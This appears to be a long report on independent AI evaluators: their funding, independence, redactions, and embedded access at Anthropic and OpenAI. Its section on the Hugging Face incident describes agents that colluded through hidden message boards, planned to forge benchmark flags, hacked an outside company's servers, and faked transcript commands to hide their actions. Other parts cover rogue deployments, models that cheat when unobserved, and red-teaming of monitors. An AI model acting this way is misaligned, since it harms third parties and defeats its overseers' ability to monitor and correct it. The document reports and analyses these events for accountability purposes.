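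Both readings could be true, because the centre could gain influence inside the government while losing the freedom to publish. The evidence so far is stronger for the loss, since the reports have stopped and the extra money is still only hoped for. But no one has identified a finding that the White House changed. Moving the officials removes a layer of scientific management between the testers and the politicians, although the centre was already under political control and never had a court's independence from the president, because the Commerce Secretary also serves at the president's pleasure.

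Congress is in the best position to find out more. It controls the centre's budget and can call officials to testify, and its auditors at the Government Accountability Office can examine the centre's work. It could ask for a list of every evaluation since May, with the completion date of each and, if it is unpublished, the reason. The list would show whether reports on American models had stopped while those on Chinese models continued, without revealing any test questions.

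## METR and other non-profit evaluators

AISI wants its July incident reviewed by METR, a non-profit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents. METR began as ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, which the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano founded. According to METR's *Updates*, the team announced in September 2023 that it would become a separate organisation, and that December it took the name METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. METR now lists more than 30 staff on its website and has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

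METR's broadest assessment so far is its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning text. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively looking for it. METR could not have reached this conclusion by testing only released products.

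### Who pays METR

METR relies on donations. Its first large grant came in October 2024 from the Audacious Project, a funding initiative connected with the TED conferences. The project raised about $38 million for joint work by METR and the research institute RAND, including about $17 million for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). Later donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street.

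METR's fundraising has grown quickly. In late 2025, its *Progress Report* (2025) asked for about $5 million for each of three lines of work in 2026. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. That is about seven times what the US government gives its own testing centre in a year, though donors may spread the money over several years. METR needs a lot of the money for salaries. Its *Careers* page describes base pay as competitive with the top AI companies. Matching those salaries is expensive, but it gives staff less reason to leave for a developer they have just assessed.

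METR takes no money from AI companies. According to its *Why donate?*, it also refuses donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". This is much stricter than the policy of Transluce, which accepts such donations. The words "at the direction of" also rule out gifts that an engineer with valuable shares in a developer might make through a foundation.

METR accepts free use of the companies' models. Developers normally charge by the token, a unit of text a few letters long, and a serious evaluation can use billions of tokens. Paying would send donors' money to the companies METR assesses, but relying on free access means a developer can make METR's work slower or more expensive by withdrawing it. Paying for tokens would remove only part of this dependence, because METR also needs the developers' permission to see unreleased models.

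METR also receives money from two public bodies, which complicates its position. AISI is a donor, so if METR reviewed AISI's July incident, it would be judging one of its funders. The EU's AI Office pays METR for technical help with assessing the risk that people lose control of AI. The contract provides a small part of METR's income, but the Office regulates the developers that give METR access, so a company might hesitate to show METR something the Office would like to see.

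METR tries to reassure the companies with strict secrecy. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a code name. The policy also covers METR's funding and its relationships with developers, so outsiders may not learn everything that would help them judge its independence. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive.

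### AVERI, Apollo Research and FAR.AI

AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, works on the rules for audits and leaves most of the auditing to others. Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI until October 2024, co-founded it in 2025. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes it as a think tank that wants to make outside audits of frontier developers "effective and universal". It helped write AEF-1, which Brundage regards as an early "bronze standard", and it plans a few pilot audits to show how better audits could work.

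By its launch in January 2026, AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a target of $13 million, enough for 14 staff, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Its donors include Coefficient Giving, Fathom and current and former employees of frontier AI companies. Brundage says that none of the current employees are executives and that no donor provides most of the money. Five developers have offered free use of their models.

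Brundage told Fortune that the employees who donated are "people who know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. He may well be right, but METR would refuse the same gifts, and AVERI does not say in its launch announcement what share of its funding they make up. The gift from AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 certificate, creates a more ordinary conflict of interest. Brundage expects insurers to push AI companies towards audits, so AIUC could gain customers if AVERI succeeds. The conflict is less serious than it would be for an auditor, since AVERI doesn't pass or fail anyone, but people who write the rules can also favour a donor.

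Apollo Research, which evaluates frontier models, takes a different view of fees from METR. It argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should receive fair pay for their work and that their field should model itself on larger, established industries. Fees can support far more evaluators than donations can, but they also give evaluators the auditor's usual worry about losing a client.

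Philanthropists are also paying for tests that a regulator needs. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports grants of $500,000 to the research group FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research for tests of whether models manipulate people. Both groups were preparing the tests for the EU's AI Office before its powers began in August. The Office therefore relies partly on grants that it does not control and donors need not renew.

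### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which it has to use to break in and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another.

Between 30% and 40% of ExploitGym's tasks are impossible because the specified flaw cannot be used as intended. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there.

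Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. They avoided this method because they expected the scoring program to read their transcripts and disqualify them, but OpenAI had not switched on any such check. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, hoping to learn how the scorer worked. On 11 July they ran their own code on its servers.

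These details come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Greenblatt took part under a contract with METR.

About 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so pre-release testing would not have covered it. METR had warned in January 2025 that models could be dangerous inside a company before the public had access to them.

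### Six days at OpenAI

On 28 July METR publicly proposed that independent researchers investigate the most serious incidents of this kind (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). It reached an agreement with OpenAI the next day. Wijk and colleagues credit OpenAI with bringing them into its own investigation, which was still under way. OpenAI therefore chose its own investigators, though it chose a group that had just publicly set out what a thorough investigation should cover.

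METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. Six resembled questions in METR's proposal. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark itself had contributed to the behaviour. The answer was yes, because impossible tasks encourage cheating. The finding is useful, but it also spreads some of the blame beyond OpenAI.

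The agreement left out the questions most likely to embarrass OpenAI. The investigators were not to judge the company's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat, nor to examine how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether it belonged to a wider pattern. OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, explaining that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. But agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and they compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

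OpenAI first planned a visit of two days and later invited the team back twice.

| Visit | What OpenAI supplied | What the team could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 selected transcripts, then about 200 more; all the messages, late on the last day | Little with confidence, because the team did not know what was missing |
| 5–6 August | Explanations of how staff had selected the data; more time with it | How agents organised their work, but the transcripts covered only a minority of the attack |
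| 15–16 August | About 1,200 transcripts, some of them already supplied | A nearly complete account, including tampering with transcripts |

The team found the gap in the second set by drawing 100 messages at random and searching the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the team could find the writers of only three. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample, estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity, and then supplied the rest.

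After the third visit, the team traced 99 of 100 messages to an agent in its data. It concluded that these agents had produced "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. That claim is slightly stronger than the sample supports, since one untraced message in 100 is compatible with a true share of about 95%. Still, few of the assessments described so far test whether the developer handed over everything relevant.

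The additional data changed the findings by showing that some agents had learned to make a transcript display one command while they ran another. The team found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases it found were small experiments, though it could not rule out subtler ones. Investigators need to know when their evidence may be false, and the report would have missed this problem if OpenAI had refused the third visit.

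The investigators spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers, but they could not search the company's systems themselves. They also could not question the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident.

Wijk and colleagues also had far too much to read, with many transcripts running to millions of tokens, so they had AI agents do most of the analysis. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model behind about 5% of the attackers. The researchers found that it tended to side with the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. They did not catch it lying, but admit they might have missed it.

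OpenAI paid METR nothing for the work but supplied free model use worth roughly $400,000, enough to pay for an audit at the lowest of the four AI Assurance Levels. OpenAI also raised the team's usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. Without this help, three people could not have analysed the material in six days. Using another developer's model would have avoided the most obvious conflict of interest, but OpenAI would then have had to send its confidential transcripts to a competitor.

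### OpenAI's right to redact

METR and Redwood could describe the general scope and terms of the engagement. OpenAI could remove any other non-public information, which covered nearly everything the investigators had seen. METR's main protection was a first-page statement on whether OpenAI had redacted anything important that the two sides could not agree how to describe. According to the statement, OpenAI made no such redactions beyond those noted in the text.

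OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although the private version contained more than 100. The team paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some context on how it trained the main model, and details of the technical resets that wiped parts of the agents' records. Most of these cuts are easy to defend as protecting trade secrets. Readers can see where the cuts are, but they must trust METR's judgement that nothing important was removed.

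The company commented on drafts four times between 2 and 24 August. Its comments covered more than confidential information, and METR changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response. It is normal for an outside expert to check facts with the company, but emphasis and tone affect what readers conclude.

In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues explain that METR depends on "strong working relationships" with companies and that they did not want to discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. They write that these considerations "impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. This unusually candid admission describes the pressure that critics of voluntary evaluation worry about. METR refused payment but still faced this pressure because it wants to be invited back.

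A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* praised the investigators but blamed OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted neutral investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US plane crashes, with a law to compel companies if necessary. The board is a fair model to aim for, but it gets its powers from Congress, whereas METR had to negotiate for everything it received.

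### After the report

METR and OpenAI published separate reports on 26 August. METR had not seen OpenAI's report in advance and did not check its claims. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that work by METR and Redwood informed its analysis, and that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validated key findings. OpenAI's account of its safeguards was outside METR's remit, though a reader might easily assume that METR had approved it.

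OpenAI says it has since improved its monitoring and now pays closer attention to the agents' reasoning, tool use and actions, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). These changes can't be credited to METR's investigation, which did not examine OpenAI's remedies and ran at the same time as OpenAI's own inquiry.

The report did give outsiders information they could use. METR's president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony on the incident to the US Senate on 30 September. By then OpenAI had also proposed a voluntary procedure for reporting such incidents publicly, with outside auditors for the more complicated ones.

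On 22 October, METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), which describes a separate test of OpenAI's internal monitoring. The test covered part of what the earlier agreement had excluded. One METR employee and one Redwood employee had three weeks for it, compared with six days for the Hugging Face investigation, and they found previously unknown weaknesses. The paper concerns the system OpenAI was using on 21 July, so it does not show how well the later improvements work.

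### Three dismissals

On 9 October, about two weeks before METR published that test, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

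The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, all three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The two accounts conflict on the company's motive but could agree on some of the facts. An employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator might still send it a document the company's rules protect. OpenAI might also have applied those rules more strictly because it disliked what METR was learning. Outsiders would need to see the messages and the rules to decide between these possibilities.

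The dispute can affect evaluators whoever is right. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR relied on OpenAI's researchers to explain how the company had assembled its data. A researcher who is unsure which answers could lead to dismissal will probably say less. Developers could reduce this problem by writing down what staff may tell an evaluator and letting staff raise safety concerns without asking a manager first.

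### A small circle of people

METR's rules on money do not cover friendships, marriages or careers. In September, Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading developers. Critics also point to the evaluators' connections with effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and have long worried about dangerous AI.

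One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. Christiano also founded the centre from which METR emerged. Curi adds that an Anthropic employee had recently left to join METR. Such moves are common, and METR hired an economist from OpenAI the year before.

A METR spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. That answers the charge that an investigator was married to a director of the company at the time, but Christiano and OpenAI may already have been discussing the seat. Axios reported the appointment on 9 September, two weeks after METR's report came out, and organisations rarely fill a board seat without weeks of talks. Nobody has shown that the relationship affected the findings. METR's policy is to disclose conflicts that it cannot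 remove, and a public statement of when the talks began would remove most of the doubt.

AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and that former employees of developers are well qualified to judge their models. The investigation supports the point about qualifications, since someone who had never worked with large sets of AI transcripts might have accepted the first 80 and stopped there. But this justifies hiring experts more than it justifies letting them assess their friends or recent colleagues. METR could assign other staff to those cases, which should be easier now that it has more people and money than it did in 2023.

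### The case against voluntary evaluations

*How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping AI Corporations*, an essay by an adviser to ControlAI, argues that METR, Apollo Research and AISI do more harm than good. ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligent AI, competes with evaluators for donations, and the author openly suggests it as an alternative.

The author argues that finding a dangerous ability protects nobody unless somebody then has to act, and knew of no case in which an outside evaluation had blocked, delayed or restricted a model. The author also argues that a company that might endanger everyone should have to prove its work safe before continuing, and that evaluations shift the burden of proof by letting the company continue until evaluators can prove a particular model dangerous. Meanwhile, the company can advertise its cooperation.

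One commenter replied that the European Union, South Korea and several American states do have AI laws, and that evaluators had helped get some of them passed. The EU's AI Office can now act on a bad result, so the first part of the argument is weaker in Europe than it was. Evaluations have also changed products without a regulator ordering it. Founders Pledge reports that FAR.AI found Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, even though it refused when asked directly. Google then built its own tests and cut the rate at which Gemini complied on these topics by more than 50 percentage points. Founders Pledge funds FAR.AI and so has a reason to praise its work, but the improvement is specific and benefits ordinary users.

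On the burden of proof, the same commenter pointed out that the public normally has to persuade lawmakers before a company faces any duty. American drug makers, for example, did not have to prove that their products worked until 1962, after decades of weaker rules. Another commenter thought that legislators would find it easier to require outside tests if competent testers already existed. These replies are convincing about how laws are made, but less so as an answer to the worry that a voluntary test reassures people in the meantime. A third commenter thought that even an accurate report that a model cannot yet cause a catastrophe might leave readers too complacent about the next model.

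The essay's other main criticism is that evaluators only appear independent, because developers decide when they get access and what they must keep secret. It quotes METR's chief executive as telling an interviewer that nothing METR had done so far amounted to "meaningful oversight", partly because confidentiality agreements left it without formal authority to alert anyone. METR concedes the same point in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, where it says it never meant to claim that it had audited anything or was holding companies to account. That is an honest reply, but many readers will take "independent investigation" to mean more than METR intends.

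The essay also lists staff who have moved between evaluators and developers, and notes that Apollo Research's first funders included Open Philanthropy, which had also funded OpenAI. The commenter who defended existing laws called this guilt by association and compared AI evaluation with finance, where regulators often hire from Wall Street because few other people understand the business. The commenter thought it would be fairer to criticise particular decisions.

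That commenter took more seriously the essay's claim, attributed to unnamed insiders, that they could not publicly oppose an AI company without losing access to its models. METR's published criticism of OpenAI's monitoring is evidence against the strongest version of this claim, but OpenAI had agreed to that test. METR could provide better evidence by listing every request for access that a developer had refused, restricted or withdrawn. Such a list would be difficult to publish under METR's confidentiality policy, because even the developer's name can be secret.

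## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and needed an invitation for each visit. On 12 September 2026, less than three weeks after their report came out, Anthropic's chief executive proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies all year round. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Embedded evaluators could check whether a company that had promised to slow down was doing so.

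The proposal, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), would have every frontier company give a team of evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. Anthropic committed to this at once, without waiting for its competitors, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a matching pledge the same day. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes the access at Anthropic as permanent.

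### What an evaluator can see from inside

Developers already publish a great deal about their models, but they decide what to include. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) highlights Amodei's concession of this point. Amodei writes that Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, yet "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". An embedded evaluator can read the internal version of a report and see what the public version leaves out.

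*Anthropic та OpenAI хочуть впровадити оцінювачів безпеки* (Сизов, 2026), an article in Ukrainian, recounts TechCrunch interviews in which evaluators said what else they would want to examine. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, wants access to checkpoints, the intermediate versions of a model that a developer saves during training. Evaluators could compare them to find when a worrying behaviour first appeared. They could also inspect the exercises that reward a model for particular actions, and read logs to check the company's claims about how the model performed.

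Checkpoints matter because models are getting better at recognising tests. Suppose an early checkpoint cheats on 8% of its exercises, a later one on 3% and the finished model on none. Training may have removed the habit, or the model may have learned to cheat only when nobody seems to be checking. An outside tester who receives only the finished model sees no cheating in either case. An insider can check what the company changed between checkpoints and read logs of the model's ordinary work inside the company, where it was less likely to detect a test.

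Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research told TechCrunch that a developer should be able to say whether a model ever tried to undermine its own safety training. Outsiders currently have to trust the company to look carefully and report the answer truthfully. Meinke thinks recent incidents show that companies do neither by default.

Insiders can also watch people make decisions. If a manager waives a set of tests, an evaluator who works in the building might hear about it that week, while there is still time to run them, whereas an auditor who comes once a year might find a record of the waiver later.

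Amodei compares the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Gyges objects that those supervisors represent a government regulator, whereas Anthropic could revoke any authority held by METR, which Amodei names as a possible evaluator. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it would check. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would probably have to turn down the audit.

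The objection about authority is the hardest to answer. METR could hire more people and move to another building, but it cannot give itself a right of entry. A company could partly make up for this by signing a multi-year contract that requires it to explain publicly any decision to end access early.

### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator, the consulting company Accenture, on 18 September in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. It will test and red-team models, test their safeguards, and assess their alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended. According to the announcement, embedded evaluators have access comparable to an employee's, including the ability to observe models during training and speak directly with staff.

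Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. That averages at least $200 million a year each, or 20 times the annual budget of the US government's testing centre. However, this is an expectation rather than a commitment, and "building capacity" could include training consultants or developing tools for other clients. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the figure how much Anthropic will pay for evaluations of its own models.

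Anthropic will pay for the evaluations directly. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, the company says it is paying because there is no pooled fund or government funding, either of which it would prefer. Several developers would pay into a pooled fund and somebody else would choose the evaluators, so Anthropic could not punish a harsh report by hiring another firm. Anthropic could have started a fund on its own and let independent trustees appoint the evaluator. But the fund would still have depended on Anthropic's goodwill, so the evaluator might have gained little independence until other developers joined.

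Accenture has other business with Anthropic too. Stanciuc reports that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture also helps companies and governments use AI, which Anthropic presents as an advantage because the evaluators will know how customers use its models. That experience may well help Accenture spot problems that a laboratory would miss, but it may also hesitate to publish a finding that alarms its own clients about a product it uses and recommends.

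The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports on a letter from that same week, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, in which researchers listed their conditions for embedding evaluators at the two companies. Accenture would have trouble meeting the AI Evaluator Forum's condition that an embedded evaluator have no other significant business with frontier developers, while METR, which takes no money from AI companies, would find it easier.

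Anthropic's own test of independence is looser. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. A consultancy as large as Accenture can do a lot of business with Anthropic without depending on it. The risk of dependence is probably greater for individual managers at Faculty, whose unit could lose a major client with little effect on Accenture as a whole.

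### OpenAI's terms for outside assessors

On 22 September, OpenAI announced plans to let outside groups assess models during training as well as shortly before release, but it named no partner and gave no terms of access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). Testing during training gives a company more time to act on the results. A developer that learns of a problem a week before launch can add a filter or delay the product, while one that learns of it halfway through training can still change how it trains the model.

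The same day, OpenAI published four areas it wanted assessors to cover and seven principles for their work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles include giving the company time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it. Security researchers often follow a similar rule, because publishing a software flaw before the maker has fixed it helps attackers.

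Delaying publication is harder to justify when a finding concerns the company's conduct. If an evaluator discovers that managers ignored a warning, publishing that fact gives attackers nothing to exploit, and a delay mainly gives the company time to prepare its response. A sensible rule would allow a delay, up to a fixed limit, only for findings that somebody could misuse.

Embedded evaluators could also make OpenAI's proposed procedure for publicly reporting incidents more reliable. The procedure is voluntary, so the company would decide what counts as an incident, and outsiders would rarely hear about the events it left out. An evaluator who could read the security logs might notice an unreported break-in, but could tell others about it only if the contract allowed it.

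### The dispute over publication

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) compares the companies' promises about publication with what they asked for in private. In September, Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

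Those two people said the companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October. Reuters published its story on 13 October, and *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarises the replies.

Anthropic said the description did not fit all its work with evaluators. Evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods, reach their own findings and decide what to publish. It reserves the right to check and approve the work of newer firms until they know its models better. OpenAI denied wanting a veto over entire reports. It normally removes confidential details, and evaluators may tell readers when the cuts are large.

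Anthropic confirmed part of the story in its reply. Accenture had been an evaluator for less than a month, so it was presumably one of the new firms. If so, Anthropic could hold back reports by Accenture, which it pays, while METR, which it does not pay, had more freedom. A newcomer might well misread a model's behaviour, which could mislead the public. But Anthropic could correct mistakes by commenting on a draft and leaving the decision to the evaluator.

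Both companies feared that embedded evaluators would take secrets to competitors. One proposal was to have company employees watch the evaluators work. This might stop somebody from copying a file, but it could make interviews less useful. An employee who wants to tell an evaluator that a manager ignored a warning will be reluctant to do so in front of a colleague, particularly at OpenAI after the October dismissals.

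Another proposal would prevent evaluators from working inside two companies at the same time. If the rule applied only to individuals, it would cause little disruption, since METR could send different people to Anthropic and OpenAI. Extending it to whole organisations would do serious harm, because there are few qualified evaluators and a group with access to both companies can tell whether a weakness is common to the industry or specific to one developer. An organisation confined to one company would also depend more heavily on that company's willingness to keep giving it access.

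### Why evidence of risk is often a trade secret

A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the evidence needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what the companies consider crucial intellectual property. The problem is worst for questions about how fast AI is improving.

Suppose a developer finds a way to train an equally capable model with a third of the computing power. An evaluator would want to report this, because dangerous abilities may now arrive sooner than the public expects and companies with much smaller budgets may soon be able to build models that have them. Competitors would want to know too, since even a vague report of a large saving would show their researchers that the method is worth looking for, and a few details could show them where to start.

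Other findings are much easier to separate from secrets. An evaluator can report that a model helped a tester plan a cyberattack without explaining how the company trained the model. An evaluator can also report that managers skipped a required test without revealing any technical details. A company that redacts findings like these probably has a reason other than keeping secrets from competitors.

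The companies also have a financial reason to stretch the definition of a trade secret. Reuters notes that they are seeking valuations of a trillion dollars or more in possible share offerings. Investors would want to know about a serious safety problem before buying, but disclosing one could hurt the sale. Nobody has shown that either company has stretched the definition.

### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

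Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It gave six METR employees equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, emphasises that the company cannot veto METR's conclusions. EconoTimes adds that Anthropic can still require METR to redact some sensitive findings, and the effects of this power were visible within weeks.

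On 5 November METR published its most detailed study of a single developer. It had sent the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

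METR examined how much AI was speeding up AI development at Anthropic. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was highly uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times as fast or as high as 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

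One of the main measurements is a public index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and when METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. On this index alone, the pace of progress could have doubled or hardly changed, so any conclusion depends heavily on the other evidence.

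METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says at the start that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That reason is both commercial and about safety, since faster competitors would also make it harder to slow the AI race. Readers cannot tell which concern weighed more.

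Readers know from the notice that Anthropic made cuts and that the cuts affected important evidence. METR also provides a table of the main evidence it could and could not discuss. A careful reader can therefore treat the conclusion as the informed opinion of a few experts and give it less weight than a result anyone could check.

But readers cannot tell from the notice whether the missing evidence supports the conclusion. METR acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently even if METR was honest. Some of the redactions were also hard to describe without revealing the secret. The notice covers only what METR saw and wanted to publish, so it would not reveal a document that Anthropic never handed over, or a sentence that METR softened to keep the relationship friendly, as it admitted doing at OpenAI.

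The amount of redaction is also a poor measure of a company's openness. A report may be heavily redacted because the evaluator saw a lot of sensitive material, and a developer that shows its evaluator nothing sensitive will have nothing to redact.

METR's access led to a public disagreement. In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the differences. Anthropic's private central estimate was just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

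Anthropic's statement was accurate, and an outsider could not have found fault with it, but it would have given readers a different impression from the internal report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This time METR could describe every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

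METR had already tested Anthropic's defences in March 2026, when one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents and, according to METR, found several new weaknesses. Together with the November reviews, this is reasonable evidence that METR will criticise a company that gives it access, though it is unclear whether METR would do so if the criticism threatened to end that access.

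Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and is in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. According to EconoTimes, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. An embedded evaluation is hard to repeat because a second team would need the same access, and the company might have replaced the model by the time that team arrived.

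### OpenAI's November pilot

OpenAI's programme began later and gave evaluators less. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls the work a pilot. The four organisations will evaluate OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models.

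METR now works inside both companies, so a ban covering whole organisations evidently did not become a general rule. OpenAI's protocol covers a secure environment on its premises, dispute resolution, communication with employees, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Cooling-off periods could help with the weakness Bak-Coleman found in the AEF-1 checklist, which does not cover past jobs or discussions about future ones.

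Altman had promised access at the "employee level". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) agrees that the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge, but welcomes it as a useful, voluntary project with credible partners. Mowshowitz also observes that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger promise.

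A pilot is a sensible way to begin, because a careless arrangement could leak the weights of a frontier model or users' private conversations. OpenAI's limits would be easier to accept as temporary if the company gave a date for lifting them.

### How much access an audit needs

The companies and evaluators have argued about access mostly from principle. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), published on 25 November, tried to measure the value of access by comparing how much an auditor gains from seeing further into a model with how much they gain from asking it more questions or having more computing capacity.

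They trained small neural networks, which they call probes, to act as auditors. Probes with the least access received only a model's answer. The next level added the raw scores behind the answer, and further levels added the model's internal layers one at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output. The researchers also varied the number of queries and the size of the probe, then looked for different combinations of access, queries and probe size that produced equally good audits. If such combinations exist, a company that refuses one resource can offer more of another.

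| Audit task | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Measure how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and a larger probe |
| Detect a developer passing off the response to one input as the response to another | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to internal layers, especially early ones |
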